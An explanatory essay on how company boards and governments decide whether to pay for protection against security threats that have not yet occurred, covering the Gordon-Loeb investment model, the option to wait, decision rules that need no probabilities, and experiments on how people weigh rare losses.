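# How leaders decide whether to prepare for security threats that have not yet appeared

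## Security threats that no one has yet observed, and who decides about them

A speculative threat is a harm that has a credible mechanism but has never been recorded against the kind of organisation that must decide whether to guard against it. For example, researchers know how a large enough quantum computer would break today's encryption, but nobody has yet shown such a machine. Company leaders can pay for protection that may turn out to be unnecessary, or wait for signs that the danger is real. Waiting is harder to justify when protection is slow to install, as it often is. Lead time, the time between deciding on a protection and having it work, can be years, and the warning before a first attack may be shorter. If a company needs eight years to replace its encryption and starts when it gets two years' warning, it will be exposed for six years.

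If a threat did not need a credible mechanism to count, the category would have no limit. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls reasoning that goes straight from "this could lead to disaster" to "so we must prevent it" a "mere possibility argument". Such reasoning is sometimes sound. A visitor to an arms factory who playfully puts a new pistol to his head should listen to a warning that it might be loaded, even though nothing suggests that it is. But anyone can produce these arguments without end, since almost any action might start a quarrel that leads to war.

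Hansson proposed two tests for ruling them out. The first is whether the harm is just as plausible without the supposed cause, and the second is whether an opposite effect, at least as weighty, is just as plausible. He was writing about nanotechnology, but both tests also apply to security budgets. A manager who warns that "a clever enough attacker could get in" gives no reason to buy one protection over another, because the warning is true of every computer system. The manager can meet the first test by naming the weakness, the capability an attacker would need and the systems that would then fail. The second test matters because protection can also do damage. For example, a rushed replacement of core software might cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

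The phrase "organisations of the kind that must decide" is open to interpretation. An attack on a defence ministry, for example, may or may not count as a precedent for a supermarket chain. Anywhere from hardly any threats to all of them could be called unprecedented, depending on how narrowly the group of comparable organisations is defined.

### Counted dangers and uncounted ones

A threat can be rare without being speculative. Most warehouses never burn down, but insurers have counted enough fires to know roughly how many will. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used fire as one of his two main examples of a hazard that businesses can manage. Nobody can say which building will burn, but an insurer who covers a great many buildings can turn the losses into a steady cost. His other example was champagne. A fairly constant proportion of bottles burst, so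 the producer includes the breakages in the price along with labour and materials. Banks can treat many kinds of payment fraud in much the same way.

A manager who has a count of past cases can work out the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. Suppose that one warehouse in 500 burns each year and that a fire costs £50 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, so a sprinkler system that removed the danger entirely would be worth about that much annually to an owner who cared only about averages. Suppose instead that the threat is an attack that has never happened, which would also cost £50 million. If one adviser guesses a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and another guesses 1 in 20, the expected annual loss is either £5,000 or £2.5 million, and there is no record to show which adviser is closer.

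Knight reserved "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for those where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Decision theorists still make roughly this distinction. Some add "ignorance" for having no information about probabilities at all.

The line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than the terms imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the only clear cases of known probability are textbook ones such as fair dice, and anyone who treats a real decision as one of "risk" is simplifying it. This is reasonable for a machine part with a long record of failures, but much less so for a new type of part, where experts' estimates are the only evidence. Knight himself conceded that a person facing a single case tends to express an opinion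 as odds and then treat it like any other odds. A board can therefore write "2 per cent" beside both a speculative threat and fire, and feel much the same about both, even though only the fire figure has a record that could prove it wrong.

Leaders cannot apply a rule that depends on a probability to a threat whose probability nobody can estimate. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes how US agencies build regulation of cancer-causing substances around such rules, with cut-offs such as a one-in-a-million added chance of cancer for an individual. Engineers have older practices that do not require a probability, such as building bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect and putting several independent barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these practices also protect against events that nobody foresaw.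 They still cost money, and someone has to decide how much extra strength is enough.

### Who decides in a company

In a large company, the request for funding usually starts with the chief information security officer (CISO), the manager responsible for protecting the organisation's systems and data. Executives, who run the company day to day, weigh it against all other funding requests. The board oversees management and answers to the owners. In Britain, a board normally includes both executives and non-executive directors, who oversee the company but do not run it and meet only a few times a year. In Germany and Austria, the board that oversees management has no executives on it.

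The CISO may never speak to the full board. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025), based on interviews with 18 senior people at or around very large UK companies, found that most of the CISOs reported to the head of IT, and that a risk or audit committee did the closer questioning. When a security matter did reach the board, the directors were nearly always deciding whether to approve a budget. A warning about a speculative threat therefore passes through several people before it reaches the directors, and may by then be only one line in a spending request.

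Boards also set risk appetite, the amount of risk they will accept in pursuit of the company's aims. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) calls on directors to define that appetite for cyber security, make it known, and satisfy themselves that the company's protections take account of "recent, or expected, changes" in technology and threats. Expected changes include dangers that have not yet struck anyone. The code does not specify how sure a director should be before a change counts as expected.

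Risk appetite is hard to apply to a speculative threat if the board states it as a probability or an expected loss, because no one has either figure. Opdenbusch and colleagues suggest more concrete decisions, such as the longest outage the company would tolerate after an attack or the countries in which it will store its data. The board can set a limit on outages without forecasting who will attack or when, and the CISO can then at least ask whether a new kind of attack would push the company past that limit.

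### How a government's decision differs

Governments face many of the same threats as companies, but they are accountable for harm to a whole population, while a company mostly considers its own losses. Governments can also compel others to prepare, and they answer to voters.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, even though the paper estimated that each dollar of preparation avoided about $15 in damage. The reward for relief is modest. *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012) estimates that doubling relief payments gains roughly half a percentage point of the vote. If governments underspend on preparing for floods and hurricanes, which have long records, they will probably also underspend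 on threats that have no record.

Not everyone accepts that voters are so short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, puts much of the blame on legislators, who underestimate how much the public values preparation. If so, their mistake holds down spending just as short-sighted voters would, but correcting it is probably easier than changing voters' minds.

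The incentives can shape the plans themselves. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok cites the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, which found that officials had planned to cope with the effects of a pandemic rather than to stop its spread. In the paper behind that post, which he introduces in *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he doubts that reorganising departments would help, because institutions adapted to everyday politics will be poor at emergencies. He prefers measures that can survive ordinary politics, such as a dedicated pandemic fund, vaccines developed in advance and temporary partnerships with private firms.

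### Two ways to be wrong

Decision-makers can err by paying for protection against a threat that never comes (a false positive, or type I error) or by preparing too late for one that does (a false negative, or type II error). Scientists guard mainly against false positives and put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where avoiding a false negative matters more. If an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with a defective engine. A board that requires proof before it pays for protection is applying the scientific standard to a decision that may be more like the one about the engine.

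But the engine is an easy case, because a delay does far less harm than a crash and an inspection will show whether the engine is faulty. Protection against a speculative threat may cost a great deal, and no inspection will show whether an attack is coming.

| | The threat came | The threat did not come |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | Protection limits the harm. The leader sees the bill and perhaps a failed attack, but not the loss avoided. | Error: the money bought nothing. The leader sees the bill, but not whether the threat was ever real. |
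| Waited | Error: protection is late. The leader sees the loss. | The company saved the money. The leader sees nothing, and cannot tell judgement from luck. |

Leaders can reliably learn a clear lesson only from the lower left cell, and only after the damage is done. Even then they may miss it, because a thief who copies data leaves the original in place, and the victim may not notice for years. The two cells in the top row can look identical from inside the company. A strong defence may persuade attackers to go elsewhere, and leaders then see the same bill and the same quiet year as if no attacker had ever existed. In the right-hand column, "did not come" means only that the threat has not come yet.

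Leaders learn poorly from experience under these conditions. If an executive turns down 20 such requests, and one of them concerned a real danger that has yet to arrive, all 20 refusals look correct so far. The psychologist Hogarth and his colleagues (2015) call a learning environment "wicked" when the setting in which people learn does not match the setting in which they later choose or predict. That description fits leaders well when they must decide about a new kind of attack after years without any attack.

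*Constructivist Coding*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, however, reports experiments in which people who saw only a selective and biased sample of outcomes performed no worse as a result. They seem to have used their general knowledge of the task to fill the gaps. This is encouraging for repeated decisions where some outcomes are visible, but the task was simple, and a board facing its first speculative threat has few outcomes of any kind to work from.

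### The preparedness paradox

In the upper left cell, successful prevention leaves little harm to see, so the preparation looks unnecessary. This is the preparedness paradox. Tabarrok describes a similar "prophet's paradox" on Marginal Revolution: the more people heed a warning, the less credit the person who gave it gets. He observes that the captain of the Titanic took the blame for hitting the iceberg but would have had little praise for missing it. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, which is part of the reason the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer did not come true. One critic of Tabarrok's paper cited those warnings as a scare that came to nothing. People still have the same argument about the year 2000 computer problem.

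Managers in ordinary operations know the complaint that preventing a problem earns no credit. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why most companies get so little from quality and efficiency programmes, and does not discuss security. The similar-sounding "prevention paradox" in public health is a different idea, that a measure applied to a whole population offers little to each individual in it (*Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*).

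A quiet year can follow either successful protection or a false alarm, so a CISO or a vendor can abuse the preparedness paradox by claiming every quiet year as a success, without risk of contradiction. Telling the two apart requires a comparison, ideally with similar organisations that faced the same danger and did not prepare. If those organisations suffered, the preparation was probably worth its cost. If they came through just as well, that is evidence that the preparation was unnecessary, unless they were protected by repairs that somebody else had paid for.

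Such comparisons are scarce, so researchers rely on several kinds of partial evidence. Economic models calculate what a decision-maker with given beliefs and aims ought to spend, but they cannot show that anyone behaves that way. Laboratory experiments can isolate what causes people to neglect or exaggerate a rare loss, though the stakes are small and the participants are seldom directors. Studies of analogy test how comparisons with past events affect judgements and whether they improve them. Interviews and surveys record the reasons that leaders remember and are willing to share. Records of what firms did after disasters and breaches show how large numbers of firms actually behaved, but only once the threat had already struck somebody. Case histories can follow one decision from first warning to final result, but because the writer knows the result, they are prone to outcome bias, which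 means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time.

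## What economic models say about paying for protection before an attack

Economists treat security spending like any other investment. A company should keep paying for protection as long as each extra pound saves more than a pound of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, set out the best-known model of this kind in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Active Cyber (2026), a trade site, still presents it as a benchmark for planning security budgets. The model suits types of attack that companies have already counted. For a speculative threat, nobody knows the probability of an attack, and the model mainly shows how much the right level of spending depends on it.

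### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model covers one period and one set of information, such as a company's customer list. A breach would cost the company λ. The probability that someone attempts a breach is t, and the probability that an attempt succeeds is v, which Gordon and Loeb call the vulnerability. They multiply the probability of an attempt by the cost of a breach to get L = t × λ. If the company spends nothing more on security, its expected loss is v × L.

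The company cannot change t, but it can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. After it spends z, that chance is S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable, that spending nothing leaves v where it was, and that each extra pound lowers the probability by less than the pound before it. The company's gain is the expected loss it avoids, minus the bill:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

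The net benefit of spending on protection is greatest when one more pound of spending reduces the expected loss by one pound. At that point, −S′(z, v) × L = 1, where S′ is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. Below that point, another pound saves more than it costs, and above it, another pound saves less. If even the first pound saves less than a pound, the company should spend nothing.

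To turn this into a budget, someone has to choose a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb tried two families:

- S = v / (az + 1)^b, where a and b measure how much protection the money buys.
- S = v^(az + 1), which makes very vulnerable systems extremely expensive to protect.

For both families, the best spending is always below 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss, and often well below it. When b = 1 in the first family, the best spending as a share of expected loss is (√x − 1)/x, where x = a × v × L. That share peaks at 25 per cent, when x = 4. Higher values of b raise the peak towards 37 per cent but never past it.

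In the second family, with L at $400,000 and a at 0.00001, the company should protect only systems whose vulnerability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Protection brings little benefit to safer systems, and for the most exposed ones it costs more than it saves.

The 37 per cent limit does not hold for every formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who changed the assumptions, for instance by assuming that early spending has little effect and later spending has more. Willemson kept the original assumptions and still found cases where the best level of spending can be arbitrarily close to 50 per cent of expected loss. When he relaxed a smoothness condition, the figure approached 100 per cent.

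In Willemson's examples, each pound removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before, until the threat has almost gone. The 37 per cent result depends on the opposite pattern, according to work reviewed in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021). Some protection works as Willemson describes. If an attacker needs only one unrepaired system to get in, repairing the last one may achieve more than repairing the first fifty. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that new protection has no fixed cost. A large fixed cost would either push total spending above their limit or make the protection not worth buying. The 37 per cent limit therefore holds only for certain formulas, and a board should not treat it as a general ceiling on security budgets.

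### The number that nobody can observe

Suppose that a breach would cost a company £20 million and that S = v/(az + 1), with a equal to 0.00001 per pound. The first £100,000 of spending then halves the chance of a breach. With this formula only the product of the two probabilities matters, so v can stand for the whole chance that somebody tries and succeeds, and L is simply £20 million. The best spending is

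z = (√(a × v × L) − 1) / a

or nothing, if that comes out negative.

If v is 0.1, the company should spend about £347,000, which cuts the chance of a breach from 10 per cent to just over 2 per cent. If v is 0.01, it should spend about £41,000. If v is 0.001, it should spend nothing, because the first pound would save only 20p. Spending is worthwhile only when v is above 1 in 200. The adviser from the earlier example who guessed 1 in 10,000 should therefore recommend spending nothing, while the one who guessed 1 in 20 should recommend about £216,000, even if they agree about the damage and how well the protection works.

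In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, called estimating such probabilities more an art than a science and described the model as a framework, not a solution. He also argued that the difficulty is no excuse for refusing to estimate. A CISO who cannot say whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000 can still calculate the break-even probability, here 1 in 200, and ask the board whether the threat is more or less likely than that. That question is easier to answer, although informed people will still disagree about some speculative threats.

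The break-even chance also depends on how long the protection lasts. The original model covers one period and assumes that the protection is worthless afterwards. Krutilla and colleagues assume instead that it lasts for years while losing some of its value, and find that the best level of protection is higher. If protection loses 20 per cent of its value a year and the company could earn 5 per cent on its money elsewhere, the last pound spent needs to save only 25p a year instead of £1. In the example, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 800 a year, and a company facing a 1 per cent yearly chance should hold about £183,000 worth of protection.

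But Krutilla and colleagues assume that the danger is already present. If the threat will not arrive for ten years, protection bought today that loses 20 per cent of its value each year will retain only about 11 per cent when the company needs it. The value of preparing early for a distant threat therefore depends heavily on whether the protection decays quickly, like software that needs constant updating, or lasts, like a redesigned network.

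Companies can also adjust their spending as they learn. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that come in bursts, with each one making another more likely for a while. In the model, a company that responds to each attack does up to 15 per cent better than one that spends at the best constant rate, and the gains are biggest for companies that start with little protection. But the modelled company faces about 60 attacks a year and loses an average of $10,000 each time one succeeds, whereas an organisation facing a speculative threat has had no attacks to respond to.

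### The case for waiting

If a company cannot tell whether a threat is real, it may do better to postpone the decision until it knows more. Economists call the right to make, postpone or abandon an investment a real option. The right to postpone is most valuable when the future is very uncertain and the company could not get its money back. In 2003 Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn used this idea to defend a wait-and-see strategy in security, in which a company postpones protection until events show whether the threat is real. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) retells their example.

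An imaginary company can pay a consulting firm $1 million for extra protection until the end of the year. The protection would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which. If it signs now, its expected net saving is $440,000. If it waits, it goes without protection for a month but signs only if the losses turn out to be high, and its expected net saving is $600,000. The option to wait is therefore worth $160,000. A manager who holds back part of the budget until a breach occurs may be making a sensible choice, though the example doesn't show that real managers wait for this reason.

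The company in this example learns from a month of small losses. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017) points out that the strategy depends on a non-catastrophic incident coming first. With a speculative threat, the first incident may be catastrophic.

Suppose protection costs £1 million and works completely. The threat has a 0.2 probability of being real, and if it is real, it will cost an unprotected company £8 million. Compared with never buying protection, buying it now is worth 0.2 × £8m − £1m = £0.6m. If a warning always comes in time, the company can wait and pay only if the threat proves real, which is worth 0.2 × (£8m − £1m) = £1.4m.

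Now suppose that the attack comes before the warning in a share f of the cases where the threat is real. The company takes the full loss in those cases, so the value of waiting falls to £1.4m × (1 − f). Waiting loses its advantage once f is above four-sevenths, or about 57 per cent, so it can be the better choice even when the warning comes too late half the time.

That tolerance for failed warnings shrinks quickly as the possible loss grows. If the attack would cost £80 million, buying now is worth £15 million and waiting for a perfectly reliable warning is worth £15.8 million. Waiting becomes the worse choice once the warning fails in about 5 per cent of cases. Waiting can save the company at most the £1 million price of protection, which is small compared with an £80 million loss.

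News that arrives too late for the company to finish the work counts as a failed warning, so projects with a long lead time have a high f even when the news is accurate. (Mosca's inequality, a formula that planners use for quantum computers, rests on a similar comparison of times.)

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when companies should adopt AI, uses three conditions from earlier research for treating a postponed decision as a real option. The company must have a credible right to act later, its losses while it waits must be limited, and it must still have a meaningful decision to make afterward. All three conditions can fail for a speculative threat. Suppliers may have no capacity left when every company wants the same protection at once, the first loss may be enormous, and the attack may bankrupt the company, leaving it no decision to make.

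The same paper separates waiting from running a pilot, which costs money now but leaves the company better able to act later. A security pilot might be an inventory of the affected systems or a trial replacement of one. In the £8 million example, suppose the warning would come too late in 60 per cent of real cases, and £100,000 of preparatory work would shorten the lead time enough to cut this to 20 per cent. Simply waiting is worth £0.56 million, slightly less than buying now. Doing the preparatory work and then waiting is worth £1.02 million, more than either. Waiting may also bring better protection. Chronopoulos and colleagues say earlier work on the option to wait ignored this benefit.

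In *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment*, Tatsumi and Goto (2010) found that a company should invest later but spend more if a threat is growing, and invest immediately but spend less if it is shrinking. A company facing a growing threat can safely wait only if it can watch the threat grow and still has time to react.

Better information reduces the value of waiting. Gordon and colleagues extend their example by letting the company join an industry group that shares details of breaches. If this information is right 85 per cent of the time, the company can expect to save $646,000 by acting on it immediately, compared with $600,000 by waiting for the month to pass. The information is worth acting on if it is right more than about 72 per cent of the time.

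The group has no breach reports to share about a threat that has not struck anyone. A report from the first victim would be valuable to everyone else, so each company has a reason to hope that another is attacked first. But the others will get no timely warning if the first victim does not notice the attack, keeps quiet about it, or is one of many companies attacked on the same day.

### Costs and reactions outside the basic model

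A company pays the full cost of its security but gets only part of the benefit, as Gordon told Congress. A breach can also hurt customers whose data the attacker copies, or business partners whose systems the attacker reaches through the company's network. Economists call these effects externalities, and L does not include them. In the £20 million example with v at 0.01, a breach might cost customers another £40 million. If the company counted their losses as well as its own, its best spending would rise from £41,000 to about £145,000.

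Krutilla and colleagues report a finding by Gordon, Loeb and others that once the harm to outsiders is at least 172 per cent of a company's own expected loss, the best spending for society can exceed that entire loss. A company that served only its owners would not spend so much. The finding follows from applying the 37 per cent limit to total harm. At the 172 per cent threshold, total harm is about 2.72 times the company's expected loss, and 37 per cent of that is roughly the loss itself.

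Executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no weight to externalities. Governments could correct for this with subsidies, tax credits or legal liability, but Gordon warned Congress that the government did not know what level of incentive to set. Choosing that level would be even harder for a threat with no record of harm.

Gordon and Loeb exclude losses large enough to end the company from their model. They assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average loss. It would therefore be indifferent between losing £1 million for certain and a 1 in 100 chance of losing £100 million. Gordon and Loeb accept that this assumption is unrealistic for a catastrophic loss, and say that a more cautious company would spend more.

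Shareholders may disagree with managers and staff about how cautious the company should be. A shareholder with stakes in a hundred companies can afford to lose one of them, whereas the managers and staff would lose their jobs. Limited liability weakens the incentive to prepare for the largest disasters. If a company worth £50 million causes £500 million of harm, its owners can lose only the £50 million, so they gain nothing from preventing the other £450 million.

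Gordon and Loeb also left out how attackers react to protection. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes an attacker who responds to how much a defender invests in discovery and repair. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to invest nothing more, to invest enough to make the attacker give up, or to invest something and accept that some attacks will succeed. Deterrence is therefore a benefit of early protection that Gordon and Loeb's model does not count, but defenders who misjudge an attacker's aims cannot count on deterring them.

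*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats attackers' capability as growing over time. The decision then depends on how fast it grows, and the paper calls estimating that rate its "binding open problem". This replaces one unknown number with another, but the growth rate may be easier to study. Researchers cannot count attacks that have not happened, but they can test what a tool can do before anyone has used it in an attack.

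A company can also change how exposed it is to attack. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on security. If a breach would be expensive and the company has weak controls over what its AI systems can access, its best response to more capable AI may be to deploy less of it. Tighter access limits reduce the damage from a breach and give the company less reason to cut back. They can also help against an intruder whose method nobody foresaw.

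### Choosing without probabilities

Some decision rules require a list of the possibilities but not a probability for each. Suppose the board in the £20 million example accepts that the chance of a breach could be 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, but will not say which is more likely. The table shows the total expected cost of three budgets, which is the spending plus the remaining expected loss. Regret is that total minus the lowest cost the company could have achieved if it had known the true chance.

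| Spending | Cost if the chance is 0.1% | Cost if it is 1% | Cost if it is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £20,000 | £200,000 | £2,000,000 | £1,206,000 |
| £156,000 | £164,000 | £234,000 | £937,000 | £144,000 |
| £347,000 | £352,000 | £392,000 | £794,000 | £332,000 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case for every budget here is a 10 per cent chance of an attack, so the board spends £347,000, as it would if it were sure the highest estimate was right. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under this rule the board spends about £156,000, a compromise between wasting money and being caught unprepared.

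Robust decision-making is a procedure in which analysts test each option in a wide range of scenarios, look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, and work out when it would fail. If the board will tolerate a total expected cost of up to £1 million, for example, spending nothing meets that limit as long as the chance of a breach is no more than 5 per cent. Spending £156,000 meets it up to a chance of about 11 per cent, and spending £347,000 up to about 15 per cent. The board can then discuss whether a chance above 11 per cent is believable, without agreeing on a single figure.

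Planning for the worst case makes some sense against an intelligent opponent, who will look for the weakest point. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (Fielder, König and colleagues, 2017) treats security as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The paper tests its method on ten security controls and 13 weaknesses, adding up to 25 per cent uncertainty to the inputs. The best mix of controls changed, but for all except the smallest budget the average expected damage moved by no more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. This should reassure a company that is slightly unsure how well its controls work, but is less reassuring when advisers disagree by a factor of 500, as the two in the earlier example do.

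Critics object that these rules can justify spending against any imaginable threat. The choice depends on which possibilities are on the list, and anyone can add to it, so a board that applied the rules to every conceivable threat would run out of money. If an adviser persuades the board to add the possibility that a breach is certain, the budget rises from £347,000 to £1.3 million under maximin and from £156,000 to about £638,000 under minimax regret, without any new evidence.

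Maximin can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that the board should spend nothing. No budget in the example rules out a breach completely, so if the board looks at the worst outcome instead of the highest estimate, that outcome is always a £20 million loss plus whatever it spent on protection.

One reply is that a board can control what goes on the list, for example by applying Hansson's two tests for mere possibility arguments. Another is that the objection applies mainly to maximin. Minimax regret counts the money a company would waste if the threat never came, and robust decision-making lets a board reject an option that is too expensive in most scenarios.

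These replies help, but they do not remove the need to judge probability. A board that leaves a scenario off the list because it is too far-fetched has made a rough judgement about how likely it is. That may be acceptable, since it is easier to judge that a scenario is too far-fetched to plan for than to choose between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. The rules are most useful when experts agree on a range but not on where in it the truth lies. If they cannot agree on the range, whoever writes the list of scenarios largely decides the budget.

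The argument about the list matters less for protection that is useful against many threats. A company might keep offline backups to guard against ransomware, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. Ransomware has a long record, so the company can justify most of the cost with an ordinary estimate of expected loss. The same backups would help it recover from an unprecedented attack that destroyed its data, but not from one that only copied it.

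## Experiments on how people and managers treat rare losses

In the simplest experiments on severe but unlikely losses, participants choose erratically even though they know both the odds and the size of the loss. Knowing these spares them most of the difficulty of judging a speculative threat.

### Insurance against unlikely losses

In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) asked people to imagine drawing a ball from each of several urns. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In another, 250 in 1,000 were blue, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. The insurance premium was always 1 point, equal to the expected loss. People bought more insurance against the likely small losses, although someone who disliked risk should have wanted it most against the 1,000-point loss.

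One explanation for neglecting rare, large losses is that people ignore any loss whose probability is below some threshold. The other is that each further point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels much less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) later defended ignoring rare risks as understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not function if they worried about every remote danger. Participants also seemed to treat insurance as an investment, which looks better when it pays out often. Judged that way, security spending against an unprecedented attack looks like a poor investment.

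Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people may be making a more calculated choice when they turn down well-priced insurance against a rare event, because finding out its true odds takes time or money. The obstacle is greater for a speculative threat, because there are no past cases to count.

Later experiments did not consistently find the preference for insuring small losses. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil (2000) gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, but with losses in money and the odds stated as losses per thousand. About 60 per cent would insure against the 1-in-1,000 loss and 28 per cent against the 1-in-4 loss. Theil concluded that the urns and points had produced the original result. That may be right, but of the four groups Theil compared, only the original one used points and only the Vienna one used losses per thousand,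 so any other difference between the groups could have had the same effect.

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1 to 90 per cent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 per cent, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. People could learn little from those rounds, since a 1 per cent loss has about a 60 per cent chance of never occurring in 50 tries.

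Two directors could therefore accept the same 1 per cent estimate and still disagree about whether to act on it, so more research into the probability would not settle their disagreement.

People may be more willing to pay for insurance against a rare loss when its odds are vague. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities, some exact and some ambiguous. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were ambiguous, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. This is evidence against the idea that boards neglect speculative threats simply because nobody can estimate the odds. But the participants knew the loss was possible, whereas a director may doubt that a speculative threat is possible at all.

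How a risk is described also affects what people choose, even when the risk stays the same. A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 22 per cent chance of happening at least once in 25 years, and Slovic and colleagues found in the laboratory that presenting risk over the longer period made insurance more attractive. A CISO could present a 1-in-200 yearly chance of attack as roughly 5 per cent over ten years. Both figures are accurate, but the company would also pay for ten years of protection, so the longer period is not by itself a reason to buy.

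In another of their experiments, students read about a disease that would infect 20 per cent of the population. When the vaccine protected half of the people who took it, 40 per cent said they would get vaccinated. When it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57 per cent said they would. Either way, the vaccine cut a person's risk from 20 to 10 per cent. A security product sold as eliminating one named threat may likewise appeal more than a broader measure that reduces total risk just as much.

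### Learning the odds from experience

Managers seldom know the odds as clearly as participants in an insurance experiment do, and they rely partly on their own experience. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared learning from stated odds with learning from experience. Half of the 100 students read a description of each pair of options. The others sampled the options by pressing buttons, as often as they liked, and then made one choice that counted.

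In one problem, Hertwig and colleagues asked students to choose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64 per cent of students who read the odds, but by only 28 per cent of those who learned by sampling the options. Those who sampled typically tried each option about seven times, which leaves a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the 32-point loss. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience.

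When a threat is unprecedented, people have experienced only years without it. Those years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A company with a 5 per cent chance of being attacked each year would still have a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without an attack. Slovic and colleagues make a similar point about bad drivers, who complete trip after trip without an accident and take this as proof of their skill.

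A company can normally learn more about a danger by looking at other companies. If a thousand similar companies have each had 20 quiet years, the danger must have been small during that time. But quiet years before anyone had a new capability are not evidence about what will happen once someone has it, because attacks that depend on it were not yet possible.

Later work changed the explanation for these results. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap arose mainly because people sampled too little and often missed the rare outcome. Some of it remained when the samples were representative, and its size depended on the kind of choice. Much of what looks like underweighting is therefore a reasonable response to incomplete evidence. A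 better sample would help, but directors cannot collect one for a speculative threat.

The students who sampled also had no warning about losses they had not drawn. A board that has heard from its CISO has a description of the danger as well as the company's own record, in which the danger has not appeared. The description encourages the board to prepare while the record discourages it, and these experiments do not show which will influence the board more.

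Leaders who have no experience of a threat must rely on expert judgement, but experts can fail to notice when a possibility has been left out. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People judged the diagram to be about as complete with half of the causes missing as with all of them included, and mechanics with about 15 years' experience were no better at noticing the omissions. Boards that plan from a list of scenarios may likewise not notice that a threat is missing.

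Experts can also be too sure of their estimates. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If experts on a new kind of attack are similarly overconfident, the true probability may well lie outside the range they give the board.

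### A simulated company under attack

Security managers have to judge lead time as well as probability. Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2018), in *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*, tested whether professionals do this better than beginners. They recruited 38 people at a cybersecurity conference, who averaged 15 years' experience in IT and security, and 29 master's students with no such experience. Each player ran an imaginary company for five simulated years and tried to maximize profit.

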